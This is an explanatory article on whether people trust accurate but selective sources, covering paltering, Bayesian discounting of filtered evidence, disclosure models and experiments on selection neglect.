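# Whether people trust accurate information sources they suspect of selective disclosure

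## What an accurate but selective source is

A source can report only true facts and still leave its audience with a false belief, because the audience draws its conclusion without the facts the source left out. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and communication researchers have studied how people treat such sources, as well as sources they only suspect of being selective. The source may be a salesman, a newspaper, a government office or a computer program that summarises the news.

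Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014), in *Artful Paltering*, asked 261 people online to imagine selling a used car. They were told that the car had failed to start twice in the past year and a mechanic had to fix it each time, but that it drives smoothly and had started without trouble the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit (about −21 °C). If a buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems, a seller who says only that it started in the cold has told the truth, but the buyer may well believe that the car starts reliably.

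Accuracy is the share of a source's statements that are true, so the seller is 100 per cent accurate. Completeness is how far a source reports the facts that would change its audience's conclusion. The seller does badly on completeness by omitting two breakdowns in a year, which would change most buyers' minds. Omitting the age of the floor mats doesn't make the seller's account less complete, because few buyers would decide differently if they knew it. Completeness also depends on what the audience is trying to decide. Someone who wants the car for spare parts, for example, has little need to know about the breakdowns. The word is often used more loosely. The American Press Institute lists completeness and accuracy as separate principles of trust in news, but its idea of completeness includes in-depth reporting and coverage of all the day's events, which is closer to volume. A newspaper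 could cover every event of the day and still omit from each report a fact that would have changed a reader's view of the event.

Selective disclosure means reporting some true facts and withholding others according to which conclusion they favour. It follows one kind of selection rule, the rule by which a source decides what to report. A selection rule can be public, as in a courtroom, where everyone knows that the defence lawyer will present what helps the defendant. It can also be hidden, as when a seller hopes buyers won't realise that he mentions only what helps the sale.

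### Lying, error and ordinary editing

A liar says something he believes to be false. Rogers and colleagues distinguish this from other ways of misleading people with the example of a recruiter who has sifted more than 100 applications, interviewed a few people and found only one, Claire, fit for the job. He wants Claire to think he has other options. He could lie and tell her that five qualified candidates could fill the position. If she asks about other candidates, he could change the subject and leave any mistaken impression uncorrected, which is a lie of omission. Or he could give her the wrong idea of her bargaining position by truthfully telling her that demand for the post is high and that more than 100 résumés came in, many from qualified people.

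The last of these is what Rogers and colleagues call paltering, the active use of truthful statements to convey a mistaken impression. They describe it as failing to disclose some relevant facts while selectively disclosing others that the speaker expects to mislead. Paltering is slightly broader than selective disclosure because it also includes misleading wording. Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) gives the example of President Clinton, who told an interviewer in 1998 that there "is not" a sexual relationship between him and Monica Lewinsky. The present tense made the sentence true because the relationship had ended by then, but many listeners took it to cover the past as well.

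People who palter, or mislead with true statements, tend to see this as morally very different from lying. In a pilot survey of 65 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School, Rogers and colleagues found that about two thirds paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 80 per cent thought of themselves as honest when they did so. These are self-reports from people whose work involves bargaining, so they are weak evidence of how often journalists or officials palter. They do suggest why paltering might be common among people who would refuse to lie, since they can do it and still think of themselves as honest.

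Selective disclosure differs from honest error. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a collection of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, contrasts the deceiver with a passer-by who in good faith gives a stranger the wrong directions. A selective source, unlike the passer-by, is accurate but means to steer its audience. Error can also make an account incomplete. A reporter may omit a fact because she never learned of it, but she withholds it only if she knew it and chose to leave it out.

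Selective disclosure is harder to distinguish from ordinary editing. Every source leaves out nearly everything it knows, because space and attention are limited. Disclosure is selective when a fact's chance of being included depends on which conclusion it supports. One test is whether the source would still have left the fact out if it had supported the opposite conclusion. A science reporter who cuts the dosage details from every story about drug trials passes this test, but one who cuts the side effects only when he favours the drug does not.

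Some selection rules pass this test and still produce a lopsided picture. In *The Demise of Trust*, Crano and Riffat describe social media platforms whose algorithms choose what to show by likes, shares and watch time. Such a rule favours striking content but does not favour any particular conclusion. A person who reads only striking things may still end up badly wrong about the world. By the definitions above, the result is incomplete but is not selective disclosure, though readers will often find the two hard to tell apart.

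### Suspicion without sight of the pile

A reader sees the facts a source reports but not the ones it leaves out. Suppose ten facts bear on whether a medicine is worth taking, and a source reports three of them, all favourable. If nine of the ten are favourable, a source that picks three at random will report three favourable ones seven times in ten. If only five are favourable, it will do so one time in twelve, but a source that reports only good news will do so every time. So the reader may be looking at a good medicine and a fair source, or at a mediocre medicine and a biased one. Checking the three facts does not help her tell which, since they are true in both cases.

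Suspicion here means the probability a person assigns to a source selecting its facts in order to steer her. It can be wrong in either direction, since she may suspect a source that picks its facts evenly or not suspect one that picks them to steer her. In a courtroom, by contrast, the audience knows the rule by which facts are selected and only has to work out how much allowance to make for it.

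A person who suspects that a source is withholding something can sometimes find out by asking. Rogers and colleagues recount an experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and Rachel Croson in which people negotiated over the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask a direct question never heard about the fault. When buyers did ask directly, most sellers admitted the fault, though some lied. A direct question makes selective disclosure harder because the person answering must reveal the fact, lie about it or visibly dodge the question.

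Newspaper readers mostly cannot question the writers. O'Neill traces this worry to Socrates, who distrusted writing because a text travels to readers who cannot question its author, and she extends it to broadcasting and the press. She complains, among other things, that newspapers omit matters of public importance, and above all that they are not required to make evidence accessible to readers. She thinks people who cannot check a source often, and reasonably, fall into "cynicism and half-belief", and may keep using sources they claim not to trust.

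### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

That last remark depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. Trust is willingness to believe a source without checking, while reliance is acting on what the source says, whether or not one trusts it. In O'Neill's example, people who seriously distrust the water company can boil their tap water or buy bottled water, so when they have such options, their behaviour is some evidence of whether they trust the company. When they have no alternative, drinking the water is poor evidence of trust, and complaining about it is not much better evidence of distrust.

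Philosophers usually treat trust as reliance plus something else, and disagree about what else it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* reports Annette Baier's influential suggestion that trust leaves a person open to betrayal, while mere reliance, such as on an alarm clock, leaves her open only to disappointment. The same entry observes that past a certain point, the more one person monitors another, the less she trusts him, which fits the idea of trust as belief without checking. Philosophers also disagree about whether anything other than a person can be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones's view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". She counts firms and government bodies as agents, so on her view people can also trust a newspaper.

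People may trust or rely on a source whether or not it deserves it. O'Neill is best known for insisting on the distinction between trust, which the audience gives, and trustworthiness, a property of the source that the audience has to judge. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the aim of having more trust stupid. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everybody else, and cites the savers who believed in the fraudster Bernard Madoff as people who trusted too much. People can also trust too little. O'Neill's lectures give the example of Cassandra, the prophetess who told the truth but whom no one believed.

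O'Neill also objects to asking whether people trust some group in general, because the sensible reply is "To do what?" She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a person can trust a selective source to say only true things without trusting it to mention everything that matters, and a single question about trust does not distinguish between the two.

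Warranted trust matches how accurate and complete the source is. The Stanford entry divides warrant into two parts. Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the source is in fact trustworthy. Trust in an accurate but selective source can meet one condition without the other. A reader who checks fifty of its statements and finds them all true has good evidence of its accuracy but has learned almost nothing about its completeness. If she then trusts it to be complete as well as accurate, she will be mistaken about its completeness, even though she checked carefully.

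### What researchers measure

Psychologists came to the subject by studying persuasion. In the early 1950s, Carl Hovland and colleagues at Yale divided a source's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, a distinction Crano and Riffat restate. Expertise is the source's perceived ability to produce valid information. Trustworthiness concerns its perceived motives, particularly whether it wants to inform people or to persuade them for its own gain. *The Dimensions of Credibility*, a textbook chapter from University of Minnesota Libraries, traces the idea to Aristotle and illustrates it with a car mechanic, who may be honest but incompetent, or skilled but trying to cheat the customer.

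O'Neill uses "trustworthiness" to mean a fact about the source, while Hovland uses it to mean the audience's impression of the source, so a thoroughly reliable source can lack it in Hovland's sense. A source that people suspect of selective disclosure fits Hovland's two components of credibility awkwardly. It may know its subject and say nothing false, but because it wants to persuade, on Hovland's account it loses credibility for lack of trustworthiness, just as a liar would. Some later psychologists therefore treat perceived bias as a separate component from perceived dishonesty.

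For news, the most useful instrument is a questionnaire by the communication researchers Matthias Kohring and Jörg Matthes, published in German in 2004 and in English in 2007. It separates trust in what an outlet selects from trust in the truth of what it prints. *Revision und Validierung einer Skala zur Erfassung von Vertrauen in Journalismus* describes two telephone surveys from June 2002, with 487 usable interviews in Schwerin and 727 in Berlin. Respondents were asked about reporting on unemployment in the news outlet they used most. The final version of the questionnaire has sixteen statements, four for each of four kinds of trust. For each kind, the table gives one statement, in translation, and the loading of that kind on general trust in journalism. A loading of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

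| Kind of trust | Example statement | Loading, Schwerin | Loading, Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of topics | Unemployment gets the attention it needs | 0.725 | 0.792 |
| Selection of facts | I get all the important information on the topic | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | The information reported is true | 0.868 | 0.857 |
| Explicit assessments | The journalists' opinions are well founded | 0.948 | 0.929 |

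In an earlier version, Kohring and Matthes counted completeness as part of accuracy. They later separated the two on theoretical grounds, because accuracy concerns only whether a stated fact would hold up when checked, while completeness concerns which further facts an outlet supplies once it has taken up a topic. A model with four kinds of trust fitted the Schwerin answers clearly better than a model with one. Trust in the selection of facts was more closely related to general trust than trust in accuracy was, and Kohring and Matthes consider it, along with trust in assessments, central to trust in journalism.

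That result challenges the assumption that trust in news is mostly about accuracy, but it needs careful reading. The respondents were rating their own favourite outlet, on a subject many of them knew at first hand, and Kohring and Matthes expected both conditions to make the four kinds of trust correlate more strongly. A later survey of 980 current and former readers of a regional newspaper again supported the four-part structure and found weaker links between the parts. Respondents also can't know what an outlet left out, so a reader who agrees that she gets all the important information is reporting an impression and may only be expressing general confidence in the paper. *The Reciprocal Effects of Perceived Accuracy and Trust in News Media* (Holtrup, 2023), which used a two-wave panel survey, found a similar effect even for accuracy. For news media in general, trust affected how accurate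 people thought the news was.

### Four views

Researchers and commentators have proposed four views of how people treat an accurate source that may be selective. The first is that people allow for the selection about as much as they should, giving a report less weight the more likely it is that the source picked it to steer them. The second is that people mostly fail to notice what is missing and draw conclusions as if they had all the facts. The third is that once people suspect a source of being selective, they distrust even its true and useful reports more than its selectivity warrants. The fourth is that people care less about accuracy and completeness than about agreement, and trust the source that tells them what they already believe.

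## The view that people discount selective sources about as much as they should

Judging whether people discount selective sources by the right amount requires a standard. Economists and psychologists usually use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs in light of new evidence. Under the rule, evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be more likely to turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. When a source chooses what to show, that choice affects how likely the evidence is to turn up in each case. Two readers can therefore rightly draw conclusions of different strength from the same true fact if they have different beliefs about how it reached them.

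### A worked example

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a source has run three tests on it. Each test comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the product is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The source shows a reader one genuine, favourable result.

If the source picked that result at random, the reader had a 0.7 chance of seeing a favourable result if the product was good and a 0.3 chance if it was bad. Her belief that the product is good should rise from 0.50 to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), which is 0.70.

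If the source instead shows a favourable result whenever it has one and otherwise says nothing, a good product yields at least one favourable result in three tests with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 0.973. A bad product does so with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657. The report is as true as before, but her belief should rise only to 0.973 / (0.973 + 0.657), or about 0.60, because a bad product would also have led to it about two times in three.

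Usually the reader doesn't know how the source chose. If she thinks the two selection rules are equally likely, she averages the chances under each and gets about 0.64.

| What the reader sees | Chance if the product is good | Chance if it is bad | Belief that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable result from a source that picks at random | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.70 |
| A favourable result from a source that may do either, at even odds | 0.837 | 0.479 | 0.64 |
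| A favourable result from a selecting source | 0.973 | 0.657 | 0.60 |
| Nothing, from a selecting source | 0.027 | 0.343 | 0.07 |

The bottom row shows how much she can learn from silence. A selective source stays silent only when all three tests went badly, which rarely happens with a good product.

The reader should also revise her opinion of the source. Across good and bad products together, a source that picks at random shows a favourable result half the time, while a selecting source shows one 81.5 per cent of the time. A favourable result is therefore some evidence of selection, and her suspicion should rise from 0.50 to about 0.62. It should rise even if the source is honest, so honest sources with good news to report will also come under more suspicion. If she sees a favourable result for each of five products, her suspicion should reach about 0.92, although an honest source covering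 five good products would show five favourable results about one time in six.

So a true report from a suspected source should count for less than the same report from a fair one, but it should still count. A reader who starts at even odds should move to 0.64. If she takes the report at face value, she ends up at 0.70, which is 0.06 too high. If she ignores it because she doesn't trust the source, she stays at 0.50, which is 0.14 too low and so the larger error.

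That ranking depends on the numbers. If a selective source had run ten tests instead of three, it would almost always have something favourable to show. One favourable result should then move her only to about 0.51, so ignoring it would be nearly right.

A favourable result can even be a reason to think less of the product. Suppose the reader knows that the source shows every favourable result it has. If it shows her only one, the other two tests must have gone badly. One success in three is more typical of a bad product, so her belief that the product is good should fall to 0.30. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. A weak argument counts against its conclusion when it comes from someone who wants to persuade and would have used a stronger argument if he had one. The same argument from someone who wasn't trying to persuade her should count slightly in favour.

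Making these calculations requires knowing how many facts the source chose from and how likely it is that the source chose them to steer its audience. Ordinary readers rarely know these numbers. Experimenters can set both, which is why most of the evidence on this view comes from games and invented scenarios.

### What silence should mean

The severe damage that silence does in the example is the basis of a well-known argument in economics, the unravelling argument. It goes back to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom about a seller who can hide evidence but can't forge it.

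Suppose every seller holds a certificate grading his product from 1 to 10, with all grades equally common, and buyers pay whatever grade they expect on average. If no seller showed his certificate, buyers would pay 5.5 for everything, so sellers with grades from 6 to 10 would do better by showing theirs. The remaining grades average 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 show their certificates too. Buyers now expect a 2 from anyone who stays silent, so sellers with a 3 show theirs. That lowers the expected grade to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 do the same. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers know that any silent seller has a 1.

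If the argument holds, selective disclosure does no harm, because a source that wants to look good ends up revealing everything. The buyer doesn't have to trust the seller, only to assume the worst about whatever he leaves out. But she must know that he has a certificate and which way he wants to sway her, and showing it must cost him nothing. She must also be this sceptical, and buyers in laboratory experiments often aren't.

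Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument breaks down when the seller may have no news. Suppose half of all sellers never received a certificate. Buyers can't treat silence as proof of a 1, because many silent sellers have nothing to show, and their grades average 5.5, the same as for sellers overall. Sellers with a 5 or better show their certificates, while those with grades from 1 to 4 hide among the sellers who have none. Buyers who reason correctly pay a silent seller about 4.6. If only one seller in ten lacks a certificate, only sellers with a 1 or a 2 can hide, and buyers pay a silent seller about 2.9. A source can therefore withhold less when it is more likely to have information.

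Buyers in Dye's setting still discount correctly on average, but they underpay some sellers and overpay others. A seller who has no evidence to show gets 4.6 for a product worth 5.5 on average, and so does a seller hiding evidence that the product is worth 1. News readers have a similar problem. When a report omits a fact, the reporter may have hidden it or never learned of it, and a reader who allows for both will be too hard on some reporters and too easy on others.

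Dye's seller has one piece of evidence or none, so once he shows something, the buyer knows he is hiding nothing else. Most real sources have many facts. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain of people who each pass on some of the evidence they have, such as parents telling children stories about whether hard work is rewarded. The parents want their children to study, so they prefer to tell encouraging stories. They can leave stories out but can't invent them, and occasionally no stories reach the next generation.

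Antić and Pei find that as failures of transmission become rare, people pass on less and less of what they know, and in the limit only the most favourable evidence survives. In Dye's model, by contrast, better transmission leaves less room for hiding. From each encouraging story, listeners also learn that there was another stretch of time in which someone may have dropped discouraging ones. The longer those stretches are likely to be, the more impressive a story has to be to make up for them. Even perfectly rational listeners, who understand the filtering and allow for it, are left with very little information, because correct discounting stops them from being misled on average but can't recover the facts that others left out.

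Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested a model of this kind in the laboratory in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. An informed sender tried to influence a receiver by showing verifiable evidence chosen from a larger pool, and the design separated the effect of choosing which evidence to show from the effect of concealing it. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions, which is encouraging for the view that people discount by about the right amount. But those predictions cover only the direction in which behaviour changes when the conditions change, so people could match them while discounting half as much as they should.

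### Why people might be good at this

Few people do these calculations in their heads, so the view needs some reason to think they get close to the right answer anyway. Dan Sperber and colleagues gave an evolutionary reason in "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010). They argued that if listeners had no defence against misleading speakers, listening would do them more harm than good and they would stop. Since people still listen to each other, they must have ways of limiting the harm. "A cognitive analysis of deception without lying" (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) describes these as a toolbox, which includes a way to track whether the other person is cooperating.

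Sperber and his colleagues distinguish vigilance towards a source's competence and good will from vigilance towards the content of a claim, which concerns how well it fits with what the listener already believes. They compare vigilance, which they don't regard as a form of distrust, to walking along a busy street, where people trust one another not to collide but watch anyone who looks careless. On this account, clever speakers have less power over crowds than people have feared since at least Plato's time.

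The evolutionary argument is weaker for selective disclosure than for lying. Vigilance works partly by deterrence, because a speaker caught lying loses his reputation. A speaker who misleads by saying only true things is much harder to catch, and if confronted, he can say he never claimed otherwise. Listeners may therefore have had less practice at spotting omissions, and speakers less reason to fear being caught.

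The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar case about the news in his 2022 essay "Bounded Distrust". He imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it reporting a mass shooting at a stadium, with live footage. He argues that she should believe the report, because the network doesn't invent such events, however much it slants its coverage. A source can be untrustworthy within limits, and someone who knows the limits can learn a good deal from it. But he says only some readers pick up the unwritten rules about what a newspaper or an expert will and won't do. Others find that a source has misled them in one way and conclude that it would mislead them in every way.

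*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the limits on propagandists who want to persuade a listener whatever the truth is, but who can't contradict what their audience already knows. A listener who understands their motives and strategy can work out roughly what is true from their slanted accounts. This kind of trust depends on understanding a source's aims as well as its record of accuracy. That is useful with a selective source, because its record may be perfect despite what it leaves out. The analysis also covers speakers who anticipate this and mislead the listener about how their statements relate to the facts, so a reader who is confident that she knows a newspaper's habits may be wrong about them.

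### Sources with a declared bias

Some direct evidence that people make sensible allowances comes from a study of used-car valuations. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value hypothetical cars. Participants saw a car's "blue book" value (a standard price based on factors such as model, year and mileage), estimates from people who had inspected the car for half an hour, or both. Each inspector was an ordinary driver, someone who had taken auto shop classes, or an expert mechanic, and was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or independent.

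Birnbaum and Stegner wanted to know how bias and expertise combine. People might average the figures first and then knock something off for bias, in which case the seller's friend would lose the same amount whether he was a mechanic or a novice. They might instead treat expertise as a cure for bias and worry less about the loyalties of a real expert. Or they might correct the estimate itself before averaging it in. That last possibility gives this formula:

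judged value = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂(s₂ + b)) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

Here s₀ is the person's initial impression, s₁ is the blue book value and s₂ is the source's estimate. Each w is a figure's weight, and b is the correction for bias, which is negative when the source is a friend of the seller. Because w₂ grows with the source's expertise and multiplies b, bias should matter more when the source is an expert.

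In a made-up example that leaves out the initial impression, the blue book value is $500 with a weight of 2, the source's estimate is $700, and people subtract $100 from an estimate by the seller's friend. If an expert's estimate has a weight of 3, people arrive at $620 when the expert is independent and $560 when the expert is the seller's friend, a difference of $60. If a novice's estimate has a weight of 1, the values are about $567 and $533, a difference of only about $33.

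The participants' answers fitted this pattern, with expertise amplifying the effect of bias. That is roughly what a sensible person should do. People treated the seller's friend as someone who knows about cars but whose figure is probably too high, so they lowered the figure and went on using it. They weighted it mainly by how much he knew.

The experiments are less informative about how people treat an ordinary selective source. The instructions spelled out the bias and its direction, and even mentioned that the seller's friend might emphasise the car's good points, so participants did not have to detect the bias themselves. The cars also had no true values, so the experiments could not show whether participants corrected by the right amount. The judgements may also have reflected self-interest, since participants who took the buyer's side gave more weight to the lower of two estimates,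 and those who took the seller's side gave more weight to the higher one.

In experiments on advice, people have also become more guarded when the adviser would benefit from influencing what they do. When the adviser's self-interest seems as great as possible, they may disregard the advice altogether. That can be reasonable for opinions, since an adviser who would recommend the same thing whatever the truth gives no information. Verifiable facts are different, because even a wholly self-interested source can show only the facts that exist.

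### Learning that a source is slanted

Outside the laboratory, no one tells readers which way a newspaper leans. They have to use the same reports to update their beliefs about both the newspaper and the world, which Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) call a doubly Bayesian problem in *Mechanisms of mistrust*.

They asked people to imagine living on an alien planet where either a blue or a green policy was better, with equal odds on each round. A news station showed a panel of five experts, each endorsing blue or green, and participants said how confident they were in either policy. The station was one of four kinds:

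- The experts at a helpful station each endorsed the better policy with probability 0.75.
- At a random station the probability was 0.5, so the endorsements carried no information.
- At an "opposite" station it was 0.25, which made the station as informative as the helpful one to anyone who reversed its advice.
- At a blue-biased station each expert endorsed blue with probability 0.9 when blue was better, but still endorsed blue half the time when green was better.

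Participants knew that stations might differ in how informative or biased they were, but not which kinds they would encounter. They spent 28 rounds with each station.

In the first experiment, 123 American adults learned after each round which policy had been better. By the end they handled three of the stations well, following the helpful one, giving little weight to the random one and at least partly reversing what the opposite one said. A Bayesian learning model that allowed for some individual differences closely matched their answers.

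The blue-biased station is the closest of the four to a selective source, and participants had the most trouble with it. When three of its five experts endorse blue, a reader who knows the station should lean towards green, because experts so biased towards blue would have given it more endorsements if it were really better. Given the probabilities above, the chance that blue is better is about 19 per cent, whereas the same three endorsements from the helpful station would make it 75 per cent. Participants' average answer for the biased station was close to 50 per cent, so they discounted it in the right direction, but by much less than the full amount. Some shortfall is reasonable, since nobody can learn a station's exact habits in 28 rounds. But the average also obscures a split among participants, as most of them shifted their answers no more than people did for the unbiased stations.

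In the second experiment, which came closer to ordinary life, 111 participants saw a second panel that they knew to be helpful but fallible, instead of the truth. They still distinguished the helpful station from the random one and, more slowly, learned to stop believing the opposite one. But they showed no reliable sign that they noticed the bias. Schulz and colleagues conclude that people are generally impressive at learning whom to trust but have trouble detecting slant when feedback is noisy. They also found that people start out assuming a station is somewhat helpful.

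This result gives mixed support to the view that people discount about as much as they should. People can learn to discount a slanted source if they regularly find out the truth afterwards, which happens with weather forecasts but not with most political news. The task also deliberately left out prior loyalties, so it may overstate how well people usually discount.

### Judging the source by the message

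In the product example, a favourable report made the reader more suspicious of the source. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their opinion of a source based on what it tells them. In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then learned who was making it and rated it again. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict.

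Reliable speakers raised belief in their claims by about 1.8 points, while unreliable speakers lowered it by about 0.7. People therefore found a claim less convincing when an unreliable person endorsed it than when it had no speaker. In a repeat with 79 people recruited online, reliable speakers raised belief by about 2.2 points and unreliable speakers lowered it by about 1.7.

Formal theories of testimony differ over whether that fall makes sense. In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source answers as if at random, so its claims should not change what people believe. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model allows for sources that tend to be wrong, whose claims are evidence for the opposite. The participants behaved more as this model allows.

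Believing the opposite of what a source says is sensible with a habitual liar but a mistake with an accurate but selective source, at least about the facts it states, because those facts are true. A reader who hears a drug's maker give a feeble argument for it may reasonably think less of the drug, but she would be wrong to conclude that the trial the company cites never took place. Collins and colleagues described their speakers by occupation or way of life, which mixes up incompetence, dishonesty and bias, so their experiments can't show whether people separate thinking less of a claim from disbelieving the facts cited for it.

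The effect also ran in the other direction. In a companion experiment with 131 people, speakers gained about 0.5 points in rated reliability when they said something expected and lost about 1.1 when they said something unexpected. The gain appeared again in a repeat with 79 people, but the evidence for the loss was inconclusive. The adjustment is reasonable in Bayesian terms, because someone who says the Earth is flat is probably wrong about other things too. But it means that an accurate source loses credibility with readers who hold false beliefs when it gives them the corrections they need.

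Reasoning this way may not lead people to agree, either. In computer simulations based on Olsson and Angere's model, groups of artificial agents typically split into opposed camps, each treating the other's claims as evidence that the opposite is true. So people could discount sources roughly as Bayes' rule recommends, given their starting beliefs, and still end up with views that are far apart and partly wrong.

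When a message doesn't fit its source, a listener can lower her opinion of either one. *Dressing up disinformation* (2026), a more recent study of how accurate and inaccurate claims affect each other, suggests a "rule of least resistance": people change their beliefs as little as they can. The pattern in its experiments persisted when participants could earn money for accuracy, and it was compatible with Bayesian updating on a speaker's credibility. The rule is tentative, but if it is right, a reader with firm opinions will usually keep them and think worse of the source.

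### True statements meant to mislead

The studies of cars, alien news stations and cough remedies all involve estimates, endorsements or claims that could be wrong. Ransom and colleagues studied when people choose to mislead with true statements, so they tested speakers rather than their audience. In a preliminary study, 96 psychology students responded to imagined situations. In one, a man comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife, who knows he has had a gambling problem, asks whether he gambled. Across seven such scenarios, 37 per cent of answers were the full truth, 37 per cent were true but misleading (such as mentioning only the poker winnings), 15 per cent were evasive and 10 per cent were lies.

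Unlike a partial truth, changing the subject gives nothing away directly, but it makes the wife suspicious. Ransom and colleagues argue that a misleading truth works by exploiting the listener's assumption that the speaker is trying to help. If the wife has already dropped that assumption, the speaker has given her a true fact that she may use to work out the rest.

They tested this with a game in which participants played pirates hiding a treasure's location from an explorer. Both players saw four maps, only one of them genuine, and the pirate had to give a hint by marking places where treasure really lay. A misleading hint resembled one of the false maps, while an uninformative hint fitted all four equally well. Participants chose the misleading hint less often when it also ruled out some of the false maps, so they recognised that a true hint meant to mislead can still help an opponent.

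In the first experiment, 120 students picked the same hints whether one or five of the six crew members were deceivers, so it made no difference how much reason the explorer had to be suspicious. In the second, the experimenters told participants whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. The 76 participants whose answers counted misled far more often when the explorer was expecting a teammate. So people who want to mislead do expect suspicious listeners to discount what they hear, at least when someone draws their attention to the suspicion. These results don't show whether listeners actually do discount it.

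Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, studied listeners. Participants guessed the size and position of a rectangle using clues from a helpful provider, one who picked clues at random, or one of two who could mislead but not lie. The paper's subtitle, "limitations in reasoning about random and deliberately misleading evidence", doesn't suggest that people discounted such clues correctly.

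Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, worked out what a listener would have to do to cope with this kind of speaker. Their example is a researcher with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. They compared two simulated listeners. The credulous listener assumes that the speaker wants to inform, so she learns quickly from cooperative speakers but is easily misled by persuasive ones. The vigilant listener allows for a possible agenda and gets closer to the truth even when the speaker only wants to persuade, but takes longer. She considers what else the speaker could have said. If most patients had improved, the researcher would have said "most", so she infers from "some" that most probably didn't.

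That is the unravelling argument again, applied to a single word. It shows that a listener can protect herself from selective truths by reasoning alone, but the listeners were simulated, so it doesn't show that real people do this. Fang, Guan and colleagues reportedly found a gap in listeners' vigilance in a 2026 conference paper, *Selective truths: How speakers mislead and listeners miss it?* Such a gap would damage this view more than the trouble people had with the blue-biased news station, because those participants could at least compare the station's endorsements with what turned out to be true. A listener who hears only selected truths can't make that comparison and has to think of what the speaker left unsaid.

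## The view that people mostly fail to notice what was left out

According to this view, most readers never ask what a report left out. They draw conclusions from the facts shown as if no one had filtered them, which researchers call selection neglect. Omissions are hard to notice because nothing in the report marks them. A lie may contradict something the reader knows, and an evasive answer usually sounds evasive, but a story that omits a drug's side effects reads just like a story about a drug that has none.

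If this view is right, a source that discloses selectively loses almost no trust as long as the selection stays hidden. Readers don't notice the omission, so they can't hold it against the source, and the facts they do check turn out to be true. In its most persuasive form, the view is that even attentive people who could correct for the selection fail to do so, because the missing facts don't come to mind.

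### Averaging the numbers on the screen

In the best-known study, *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid people at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew the numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average of all six was above or below 100. The computer then showed more of the numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. Someone who had guessed "above" saw every remaining number over 100, and saw lower ones only if fewer than three of the remaining numbers were over 100. Enke had in mind news outlets and social networks that show people what fits their existing beliefs. Participants knew how the computer chose which numbers to show, and couldn't start until they had correctly answered questions about it.

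In one round, people who started with a 150 then saw 110, 150 and 110. Those four numbers average 130. But two numbers were missing, and both had to be below 100, or the computer would have shown them. A number below 100 is equally likely to be 50, 70 or 90, so the best guess for each is 70, which brings the estimate down to 110. A comparison group saw the two 70s on the screen, so they had the same information without having to infer it. Their median estimate was 110, compared with 120 among people who had to infer the missing numbers.

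Enke placed each estimate on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. Over eight rounds, the 74 people with missing numbers scored about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the comparison group. The mistake cut their expected earnings on the estimates from €10.32 to €6.33.

The average hides large differences between people. Among 224 participants in three versions of the task, roughly a third were about right, while 51, a little under a quarter, answered almost exactly as if the missing numbers didn't exist. Most of the others were inconsistent from round to round, but their errors tended in the same direction. Enke's figure of 60 per cent is easy to misread because it combines the people who got the answer right with those who ignored the missing numbers completely.

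The habit also persisted. In one version, 75 people first did six practice tasks and learned the true answers, but they neglected the missing numbers just as much afterwards. In an earlier experiment, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two other people who had the same filtered evidence, but they mostly kept their own.

### Forgotten, or too hard to correct for

People might make this mistake because they forget that some numbers are missing, or because they remember but don't know how to allow for the gap. The difference matters for trust because people have a reason to be wary of the source only if they remember that something is missing.

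Enke's evidence mostly points to forgetting. When he asked participants for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80 per cent answered correctly, so most could do the necessary arithmetic. They also weren't rushing, since they took an average of 48 seconds per task, compared with 52 in the comparison group.

He then had the computer draw eight numbers and show four of them at random, so the best guess for each missing number was 100. Many people still averaged the four they could see, and neglect was about as common as before. Difficulty in understanding biased selection can't explain that result, since the selection was no longer biased.

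Another test made the visible numbers harder to handle without changing the missing ones. In a simple version, every number was 70 or 130. In a complex version, the high numbers ranged from 104 to 150, but the low ones were still all 70, so anyone who had guessed "above" only had to remember that each missing number was a 70. In one round, people in the simple version saw 130 four times, while those in the complex version saw 150, 104, 148 and 114. Average neglect was 0.13 in the simple version and between 0.2 and 0.3 higher in the complex one. Reducing the draws from six to two had a similar effect. People who are busy processing the information they see seem to have less attention left for what is missing.

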